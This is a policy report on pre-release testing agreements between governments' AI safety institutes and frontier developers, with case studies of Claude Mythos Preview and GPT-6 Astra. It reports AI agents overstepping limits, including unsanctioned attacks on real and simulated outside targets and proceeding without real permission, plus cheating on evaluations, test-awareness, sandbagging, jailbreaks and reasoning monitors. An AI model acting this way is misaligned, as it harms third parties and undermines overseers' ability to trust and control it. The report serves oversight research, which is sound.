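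The other sections of the Google DeepMind memorandum cover a possible "Gemini for Government" offer, a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum, automated laboratories, and priority access for British scientists to the company's research tools.

Google DeepMind's account of its agreement with the institute is broader than the text DSIT published. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote that the company had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its most capable models. They announced a new memorandum focused on safety research, under which the company would share proprietary models and data and publish joint reports. The planned research covers monitoring a model's written reasoning, the effects of AI on users' wellbeing, and simulations of economic tasks. The memorandum that DSIT published has no clause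 on joint reports. Either Isaac and Larter described it loosely, or the institute has a second, unpublished memorandum.

All three British texts are voluntary and not legally binding. They also make DSIT a prospective customer of companies whose models its institute tests. By July 2025 the government was already using OpenAI's technology in a chatbot for small businesses and in Consult, a tool that sorts replies to public consultations. The drafters anticipated one resulting conflict of interest, stating that Google DeepMind's participation would neither help nor harm the company in future competitions for contracts, but they included no similar assurance that commercial ties would not affect the institute's testing.

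British access before release predates all of these documents. The institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in June 2024, nearly eight months before DSIT signed the first memorandum, and both the Anthropic and OpenAI texts refer to an existing partnership with the institute. That partnership may rest on confidential contracts, since each memorandum does not affect other binding agreements, or on little more than habit and good relations. So when the White House asked developers to withhold models in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could comply without departing from their published memoranda.

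Microsoft announced its British and American agreements together. The British one covers research on evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and on how conversational AI interacts with users in sensitive situations. Its text does not appear to be public.

### Agreements with other countries

Australia has followed the British pattern. The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April 2026 that provides for technical exchanges with safety bodies, including Australia's AI Safety Institute. The memorandum has no clause on access to models, and most of it concerns productivity, energy, data centres, start-ups and the public service.

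Australia and Britain signed their own agreement that May, while the Australian institute was still being set up. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), the two countries aim to share information on emerging capabilities and good testing practice. Australia might learn about unreleased models second-hand through this exchange, as the American institute did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the stated aims do not extend to sharing test results for such models, and a developer could reasonably want a say before another government received them.

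Microsoft is working with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to extend a safety benchmark to more languages and cultures, but does not mention giving those institutions early access to its models. No institute outside Britain and the United States appears to have announced an agreement for access before release.

In the table below, "not disclosed" means the parties have not published the text, and "no clause" means the published text contains nothing on the point.

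| Parties | Date | Access before release | Legal force | Confidentiality | Publication of results | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | 29 August 2024, since renegotiated | Yes, to "major new models" in the 2024 version | Voluntary | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| US institute with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | 5 May 2026 | Yes | Voluntary | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
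| DSIT with Anthropic | 13 February 2025 | No clause | Not legally binding | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| DSIT with OpenAI | 21 July 2025 | No clause | Not legally binding | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| DSIT with Google DeepMind | 11 December 2025 | "Priority technical access", with no timing | Not legally binding | Data protection terms only | No clause | Ends after 36 months; no clause on leaving early |
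| UK institute with Microsoft | May 2026 | Testing of frontier models; timing not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Australian government with Anthropic | 1 April 2026 | No clause | No legal effect intended | No clause | No clause | No clause |

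## What testers receive, in what form and for how long

The written agreements leave most practical questions for the developer and the institute to settle one model at a time. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI let the UK institute (AISI) test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the test ran from 10 to 13 November and OpenAI launched the model mid-month. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), alongside those for two older OpenAI models.

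### From notice to publication

A test begins when the developer tells the institute that a model is coming, and the developer decides when to do this. If notice comes late, testers lose time while they free up staff and computers. They may get no notice at all if the company thinks the model is too minor to mention. GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time GPT-6 Astra took, though its name makes it sound like a modest revision.

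The developer then chooses which version to hand over. An early version gives testers more time but may be weaker than the released model. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was probably already on the market when the institute tested it, because OpenAI launched it in September and the institute, which began its harder networks only after April, spent five months on Zero Energy. Even with a released model, testers needed OpenAI to turn off the cyber safeguards and had to trust that it had turned off the right ones. If a developer accidentally leaves a filter running, testers may attribute the resulting failures to a lack of skill.

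Next, the two sides connect the model to the test. British testers agreed in 2023 to work on company machines, so GPT-6.2 Astra presumably ran on OpenAI's computers and sent its commands to the institute's network. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute kept internet access off throughout. The institute also monitored the models' actions separately to keep them within the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test*. It had good reason to be careful, because AISI had disclosed earlier in 2026 that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

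The institute designs the test itself. Its Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes three separately administered groups of Windows machines, for corporate work, management and research. Their protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated defences on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no login. It had to recover the password hash of the research network's chief administrator. An attacker can reuse this scrambled form of the password to log in. The institute gave the models this goal but no hints.

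SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the network. The builders had not planted a complete route to the goal, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found none when it reviewed the design. The models therefore had to work out an attack that nobody involved knew about, and they did so by forming hypotheses, running experiments and writing their own tools.

The institute's review missed a wrongly configured router, though, which let the models reach protected internal services from the start and skip the first stage of the break-in. The institute had also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked poorly inside the simulation. These faults make the result weaker evidence about a company's outer defences, but they don't explain all of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur reported that the next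 version will test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

While the runs are under way, testers work on elicitation, getting the model to show its full ability. They write its instructions, give it tools and build a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to other programs and tracks its progress. Their time and computing capacity limit what they can try. According to Help Net Security, the institute thought that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

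The testers must then establish what happened before they can draft findings. A model may reach the goal by exploiting a flaw in the test, and AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Checking for this takes time because the runs are long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so a team cannot read twelve such runs in full. AISI has built a tool called Transect to help evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

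A developer will usually want to see the testers' draft. It can correct errors, such as a wrong setting, and ask the testers to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. It can also press for gentler wording, and testers who hope to receive the next model have a reason to agree. Neither the announced American terms nor the published British memoranda include any rule about this review, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company's comments corrected a finding or softened it.

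The developer decides whether to release the model, using its own standards. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests something close to this, and CursDeGuvernare reported that the models' behaviour supported OpenAI's decision to place both at that level. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of the test, with stricter safeguards than the tested version had. It is not clear whether the company had the institute's results by then. Companies can also respond differently to strong results. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* recounts that OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic held back Mythos, although the two models had similar cyber abilities.

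The public saw the findings last, about two weeks after the launch. The prime minister had seen them before a speech on 30 November, the day before publication. When they were published, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It could have given that warning before the launch if the institute had published sooner, though a rushed report might have missed the router error. The American institute has not been free to publish its assessments since June 2026, so it may now share its results only in a private briefing.

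### What each form of access lets a tester conclude

Anyone with an account can test what a finished product gives ordinary users and whether known jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, work on it. Even a hundred failed attempts do not prove that the safeguards will hold, because the next attacker may have a better method. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against its new models, which is a sensible check but covers only attacks that somebody has already found.

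Even the finished product may differ from one user to another. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. A tester on an ordinary account could therefore see fewer refusals than a tester on a flagged one. Testers need to know which setting was on to interpret their results.

Tests of the finished product also cannot distinguish a model that refuses to help from one that is unable to. Testing a model with reduced safeguards largely solves this problem. The Zero Energy results show that two models can carry out a long attack once their cyber safeguards are off, but not that a customer could get either model to do it. Testers also need to know which safeguards the developer removed. Filters outside a model are easy to switch off, but the model may still refuse because of its training, which can hide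 some of its ability.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Testers who can read it have a better chance of learning why a run failed, whether the model was cheating and whether it suspected a test. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere. Models can find out a good deal about where they are. In April 2026 AISI described how an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators. Written reasoning is useful evidence of whether a model suspected a test, but it may leave out or misdescribe what led to an action. A summary supplied by the developer is less useful than the full reasoning.

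Fine-tuning, which means training a model further, lets testers check whether a missing skill is absent or just easy to restore. AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data, and found the filtering effective but not necessarily durable once someone fine-tuned the model. A tester who could only ask the models questions would have seen that the filtering worked, but not that fine-tuning might undo it. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. It matters less for a hosted model if the developer doesn't let customers fine-tune it, though someone who stole the weights could still do so.

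Internal documents can show testers what they cannot learn by prompting the model, including how the developer trained it, what the developer's own tests found and how the developer supervises staff who use it. OpenAI, for example, describes a safety evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it, but an outsider would need the records to judge whether that evaluation was demanding. The UK's AISI has had some access of this kind, since it has tested the internal monitors that frontier companies use to catch misbehaving models. The weakness of internal documents is that the company writes them and chooses which ones to share.

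Testers who have the weights can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like, retrain it without asking the developer, and study its internal calculations. This might help them detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging and researches "white box" techniques, which use a model's internal workings as well as its answers. The companies refused to hand over weights in 2023, and their fear of theft was reasonable. A developer could instead run the analysis on its own computers under the testers' direction. This would protect the weights but leave the testers dependent on the company's staff.

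A tester can have extensive access of one kind and still lack information that another kind would provide. For example, a tester with the weights but no documents may know very little about how the company plans to supervise the model. A version with reduced safeguards and visible reasoning is probably enough, in most cases, to answer the narrow question of what a model can do in a cyberattack. Testers need deeper access to assess claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability or will behave well when nobody is watching.

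### Why a short test gives a lower bound

Breaking into a network once shows that a model can do so under those conditions, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because it may have had poor tools, too few attempts or too little time. Further testing can therefore add to the list of a model's known abilities but can rarely shorten it. This is why the UK institute described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post reported.

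The amount of computing a tester allows is one of the main limits. For its April test of Mythos Preview, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks. The model was still improving as it approached that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. Some of the institute's other measurements have used much lower limits. Its February estimate of the length of cyber task that models could complete, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, was based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

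That smaller limit may have been adequate for the narrower tasks it was set for. On Zero Energy, it would have stopped a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run about 3% of the way through, after roughly half an hour, and the institute would have recorded a failure. Even the limit of 100 million tokens might have been too low for GPT-6 Astra, whose median run cost $429, compared with $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the two models cost about the same per token, GPT-6 Astra used about 187 million tokens.

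Chance also matters, because a model that can solve a problem will not solve it every time. AISI reported in May 2026 that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30% and each attempt was independent, a tester who made only three attempts would have about a 34% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of seeing them all fail and missing the ability. With ten attempts, that chance falls to about 3%.

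Success is also more convincing when repeated. A model that succeeds in three runs out of three might still have a true success rate as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its completed runs, which puts its true rate above 76% at the same confidence level.

A test can also overstate a model's ability. The router error made Zero Energy easier than the institute had intended, and no security team was watching the network. Cheating can make a failure look like a success. The "floor" therefore applies only to that network, and the models might do less against a real company.

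The results of cyber tests depend heavily on the target. Irregular, a private company that tests models' cyber abilities, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The UK institute then found that the model could defeat a hardened network, Zero Energy, every time. The two findings are compatible because Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have. But anyone who took Irregular's finding as a limit on the model's general ability would have been too confident.

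### One week compared with thirty days

Many headlines about Zero Energy said the attacks took five hours, but that was the fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median is a better guide for planning a test, since half of the runs took longer. Help Net Security, drawing on the institute's technical report, gives medians of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

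The table shows how many complete runs would fit into a week and into thirty days if every run took the median time and the computers were never idle.

| Model | Median run | Ten runs in sequence | Complete runs in 7 days, one at a time | Complete runs in 7 days, four at a time | Complete runs in 30 days, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | 17.8 days | 3 | 12 | 16 |
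| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | 6.4 days | 10 | 40 | 46 |

A week is therefore too short to test GPT-6 Astra properly if testers can do only one run at a time. They could finish three runs, but a fourth would end more than two hours after the deadline. If they needed two days to set up and check their work, they would finish only two. Thirty days would allow sixteen runs, or about ten with more than a week left for analysis.

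Running several attempts at once removes much of this difference, and the institute must have done so in November. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median length take about 185 hours in total, but the four days from 10 to 13 November contain only 96. If all twelve took place in those days, about two were running at once on average. Fitting twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra into the same period would have required about six at once.

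Twelve median runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $5,100 at the reported figure, so the token bill would not have been an obstacle. But each simultaneous attempt probably needs its own copy of the network, because an attack changes the machines, and somebody has to monitor them all. The developer must also provide enough computing capacity when it may be busy preparing the model for launch. It can therefore slow a test without refusing anything, by limiting how many requests testers can make at a time.

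Parallel runs also cannot replace the time testers need to learn from failure. When a model gets stuck, they read the record, improve the tools or instructions and try again, so each round has to wait for the one before. With runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's, a week allows at most three rounds, and fewer after allowing for reading time. Thirty days might allow ten. The longer window would help most with a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, because more effort might have shown whether it really lacked the ability. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded every time, another month on the same network would have added little.

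Preparation can also make up for a short window. The institute got a clear answer in four days because it had spent five months building the Zero Energy network. It had planned to use the network for several months and expected no public model to solve it in 2026. Two models now solve it every time, so the institute can use it to compare the capability of stronger models only by their speed and cost. If its next network isn't ready when the next model arrives, the institute may learn less from thirty days of access than it did from those four.

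### When the model changes after the test

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so the saved copy, or checkpoint, that testers receive may differ from the version customers get. In November 2025 AISI published results for what it called a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Readers need to know what changed between the snapshot and the release before they can apply those results to the finished model.

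Results can differ greatly between checkpoints of the same model. In tests that the institute reported in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network, but no model had completed Cooling Tower, a harder one. Within weeks, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts, which made the earlier finding out of date. Some of that change may have been luck, since a model with a modest success rate can easily fail a first round of attempts. But the model's name had stayed the same, so a company or an official who relied on the April result would have had no obvious reason to look for a new one.

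Test results can become outdated when a developer tightens or loosens safeguards. OpenAI told reporters that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections against high-risk cyber requests, and that wider access required an additional security review. The institute tested the model with safeguards off, so its results cannot show how well those protections work. Even if it had also tested the protections, a late change to reduce refusals of harmless requests could have opened a gap that its testers never saw. New tools or a larger computing allowance can also let a model achieve more, even if its weights stay the same.

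Testing an unfinished model for a month produces more evidence than a shorter test, but the developer may have replaced that version by launch day. Freezing the model for the month would solve this but delay the release, which developers dislike. Testers could shorten the delay by doing the slow work on an early checkpoint and repeating a small set of decisive tests on the final version. The developer would then have to tell testers what it had changed and give them a few more days, and no announced or published agreement obliges it to do either.

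## What the tests have found and what developers changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that government testing led them to fix weaknesses in their safeguards. Neither the companies nor the institutes appear to have said that a government tester's findings led either company to postpone or cancel a release. The public evidence comes mainly from a few cases between October 2024 and September 2026. In most of these cases, only the developer and the institute know what happened between the test and the launch, so it matters who makes each claim.

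### The joint tests of 2024

On 19 November 2024 the two institutes published their first results on the same model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released it on 22 October under the same name as the model the UK institute tested in June. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on biology, cyberattacks, software and safety.

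US AISI published an overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and a longer technical report. In the report, US AISI (2024) explained that it had used a language model as a judge when it tested Claude's safeguards. An automated judge can grade far more answers than a person, but it also makes mistakes, so the institute described how it had developed the judge. In the software tests, it counted the messages in each attempt before Claude submitted an answer, which helps to distinguish a model that worked at a problem and failed from one that gave up early.

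The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, thought the results on biology and safeguards showed "significant shortcomings". It pointed to how well Claude did at biological research when it had specialist software for analysing biological data. Researchers would value that skill, but it becomes a security problem if the safeguards fail.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms that the joint testing was "pre-deployment", so the testers had the model before customers did. This does not show that Anthropic had their full results by 22 October, and nobody seems to have attributed any change in the model to the joint testing. The addendum adds that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made its own assessment.

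The timing is clearer for OpenAI's o1, which the institutes tested next. NIST says they shared their findings with OpenAI before the public release. Engineers, scientists and subject specialists from both institutes tested the model on cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development, but this time not on safeguards.

The institutes compared o1 with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o and with both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether it could do more than models already in use, which is probably the most useful thing to know shortly before a launch. NIST cautioned that the comparisons were intended only to show relative improvement. Relying on them is also risky because small gains from one model to the next can add up to a large increase that no single comparison reveals. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put a section on the limits of the results before the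 methods.

A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, reporting how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), dated 5 December, mentions that the two governments' institutes had tested "a version of the o1 model" but leaves out their results. The institutes published them thirteen days later, on 18 December. OpenAI does not appear to have said what it did with the findings.

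### The safeguard fixes of 2025

The best evidence that government testing changed products comes from two posts that Anthropic and OpenAI published on 12 September 2025. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work that began with consultations and became a continuing partnership. Government teams had access to Anthropic's systems "at various stages of model development". OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an update on its work with the two institutes.

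The institutes' task was to attack the companies' protections and help repair them. UK AISI assigned specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems fail, to work closely with the developers. It said it did this to improve governments' understanding of AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

AISI has since written that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, some of which opened new routes to universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each, so finding one can matter more than finding a dozen narrow flaws. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the two institutes' work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse with "concrete improvements in our systems".

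*OpenAI CAISI UK AISI Partnership Strengthens AI Security Through Joint Red-Teaming* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's September post by the AI news site LLMBase, says testers also found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. It describes the fixes as rapid. The account is second-hand but fits with what OpenAI has said elsewhere.

These fixes are limited evidence for testing before release, because testers can also look for jailbreaks in a product that is already on sale. Anthropic's "various stages" probably include the period before a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the UK institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but AISI did not specify in its own statement when it found them.

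There are also fewer independent accounts than the number of announcements suggests. When NIST credited the institutes' work with these improvements, it referred readers to the companies' own posts. Both the companies and the institutes had an interest in showing that the collaboration worked. Still, a company gains little by inventing weaknesses in its own products, so the testers probably found real ones. Without a later test by somebody else, it is harder to judge whether the fixes held.

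The UK institute published its first trends report that December. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models and could still get past the safeguards of all of them, but that this took 40 times longer than it had two years earlier. Fixes prompted by government testers may account for some of the improvement, but the companies were also strengthening their safeguards on their own initiative, and the figure does not show how much each contributed.

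Developers can act most easily on flaws in safeguards. Testers hand over a working example, and the company's engineers reproduce it and can often fix the flaw without delaying a launch. OpenAI also asks private testers to submit records of their attacks so that it can reproduce and fix the problems, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A finding that a model is very good at hacking has no comparable fix. The developer can add protections, restrict who gets the model or accept the risk, and each choice is a business decision as well as a technical one.

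### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the institute ran on the model. The simpler tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete any task at that level before April 2025.

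Each of those tasks involves a separate skill, but a real attacker has to combine many skills. The institute also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps from first exploration to complete control. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

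With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that, in the institute's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same network twice in ten attempts and succeeded at 71.4% of expert-level tasks. These results do not show which model was better at hacking.

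*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That was double the success rate of a month earlier, but if the two versions were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, the harder network, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

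The institute built the Cooling Tower network to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In its failed April attempt, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about how it would have handled the equipment.

The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once it had a way in. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test networks had no defenders or defensive software and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute had also told the model to attack and given it network access.

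The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that the institute had early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic was keeping the model from general release, and Shah reported in May that the company still considered it too powerful for that. The institute therefore published its findings before the public could use the model. It did not publish its test dates, and it may not have finished testing before Anthropic's first partners had the model.

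The test was useful because people disagreed about whether Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed, and the company's warning that the model was too dangerous to sell also advertised it. The institute had been running cyber tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms. Its results supported Anthropic's claim that the model was a substantial advance. There are no reports that the test led Anthropic to hold the model back. The institute directed its practical advice to organisations that might be attacked, telling them to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs.

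### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted work on Astra before governments tested it. In August 2026 it announced that it was pausing those internal activities with the model that did not yet meet its stronger security requirements, and that it "will work with relevant government agencies" on testing. OpenAI later concluded from its own investigation that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyber capability. It released the model on 3 September.

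The UK institute's part in the system card concerns alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. Its testers wanted to know whether Astra would attack outsiders during an exercise without being asked. Agents had already acted against real targets in one of the institute's own tests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI later investigated why, in that incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install.

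The institute built a simulation to test Astra. The model was given a difficult cyber task that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models wrote the replies to Astra's commands, so it could not reach any real network or outside software project. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%).

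Clearer instructions therefore prevented most of the attacks. At the remaining rate of 0.4%, 10,000 such runs would still produce about 40 attacks. But the testers had designed the scenario to be tempting, so the rate is not an estimate for ordinary use.

In a group of runs that were especially likely to lead Astra to exceed the limits of its task, its written reasoning considered those limits every time. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising in its reasoning that they were automated.

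The main doubt is whether Astra believed that any of this was real. It often considered that it might be in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. However, the institute pointed out that in real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits. Such a mistake could lead a model to harm real people.

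Apollo Research, a private testing company, had the same problem in its tests of Astra. The model's outputs expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

The UK institute also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research inside a simulated company. It found no sabotage and very few refusals to help, but cautioned that both of its tests covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour. Other work by the institute, which OpenAI mentions in the card, suggests that the length of task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold. That makes a model harder to supervise, because monitors rely partly on reading its reasoning.

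The card includes the institute's main findings, so OpenAI had them by launch day. But the institute had not yet determined how much the model's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected the results. OpenAI noted that follow-up experiments were still under way, and it released the model before they were finished.

OpenAI did add a safeguard against this kind of behaviour. A monitoring system now reads Astra's reasoning and actions when customers use the model with tools, and can pause a conversation if it detects serious trouble. OpenAI attributes the system to its own internal use of Astra. The institute's findings may have strengthened the case for it, but OpenAI does not appear to credit them with this or any other change to the model.

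OpenAI and AISI also gave different impressions of whether Astra was an improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch, and in the system card OpenAI called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. The card's section on AISI's findings did not include that comparison, so readers on launch day saw only the favourable one.

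OpenAI had evidence for its view. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found serious misbehaviour in 34 with Astra and 73 with Sol. In a later version of another test, the company gave the models a difficult hacking task and placed a vulnerable, off-limits system beside it. Sol tried to break into that system in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did.

Both sides could be right, because a model can behave better on average and worse in one particular situation. In OpenAI's own replay, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol but had fewer serious incidents overall. Six days after launch, OpenAI amended the card to explain how the off-limits test related to Astra's training and to warn that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. A test that resembles the training is a poor guide to how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. The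 institute's simulation was new, so it is the better check of whether good behaviour carries over, though doubts about its realism remain.

The card would have been more useful with fuller details of the institute's test. It gives the length of Apollo's access and describes the version Apollo tested as near-final, but it omits both details for the institute. OpenAI has argued, in its post on shared standards, that evaluations should disclose the system tested and the resources available to the testers.

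### No documented case of a stopped release

| Test | Finished before release? | What changed at the developer | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Tested before release; unclear when Anthropic had the full results | No change attributed to the test | Anthropic and both institutes, on timing |
| o1, 2024 | Yes; OpenAI had the findings | No change attributed to the test | NIST, on timing |
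| Safeguard work, 2025 | Unclear; access came at various stages of development | Fixes to safeguards | OpenAI and Anthropic, with support from both institutes |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Before general release; test dates not published | No change attributed to the test | Stephenson Harwood, on early access |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Main findings yes; follow-up experiments no | No change attributed to the test | OpenAI, on timing |

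Neither institute's findings appear to have stopped or postponed a release. OpenAI did pause some internal work on Astra, but it did so under its own rules and before the government testing it had promised. Anthropic decided on its own to withhold Mythos Preview. The American government used export controls to force Mythos and Fable offline, but only after their release, and the US institute's results seem to have had little influence.

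This could mean that the institutes never found anything serious enough to justify a delay. Most of their published findings describe what a model can do, and a developer can reasonably respond by strengthening safeguards instead of delaying the launch. It could also mean that the findings arrived too late, or that companies gave them little weight. The Astra results are the hardest to reconcile with the first explanation, because the institute had reported attacks on outsiders and was still investigating them when OpenAI launched the model.

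A company could also have delayed a release after a bad result without outsiders knowing, because companies don't usually announce their planned launch dates. But developers sometimes disclose that they have held work back, as OpenAI did in August, and a company that had waited on a government finding would have had good reason to publicize its caution.

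## Late, partial and missing access since mid-2024

By the end of 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had each given both institutes a model to test before its release. That spring, the press had reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute such access. Yet in March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, before the institute had received it. The company confirmed this only in August, when about 60 British parliamentarians complained that it would not reveal who had tested the model.

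### The record, release by release

Developers often announce that a government institute has tested a model, but they rarely disclose for how long. The evidence on Meta and xAI is especially thin. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted criticism that Meta's safety report for Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and, according to TIME, had not published a safety report for it by the end of August.

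The table covers those two models and others whose testing a developer, an institute or the press has described. It is not a full list of releases, and institutes may have tested models that it omits. "Not stated" means the source in the last column does not give the detail, and it is not evidence that the company refused access.

| Model and release date | Institute | Before or after release | Length of test | Who says so |
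|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), June 2024 | UK | Before | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), October 2024 | UK and US | Before | Not stated | Anthropic and AISI |
| o1 (OpenAI), December 2024 | UK and US | Before | Not stated | OpenAI and NIST |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind), March 2025 | UK | After | Not stated | Google DeepMind, to TIME |
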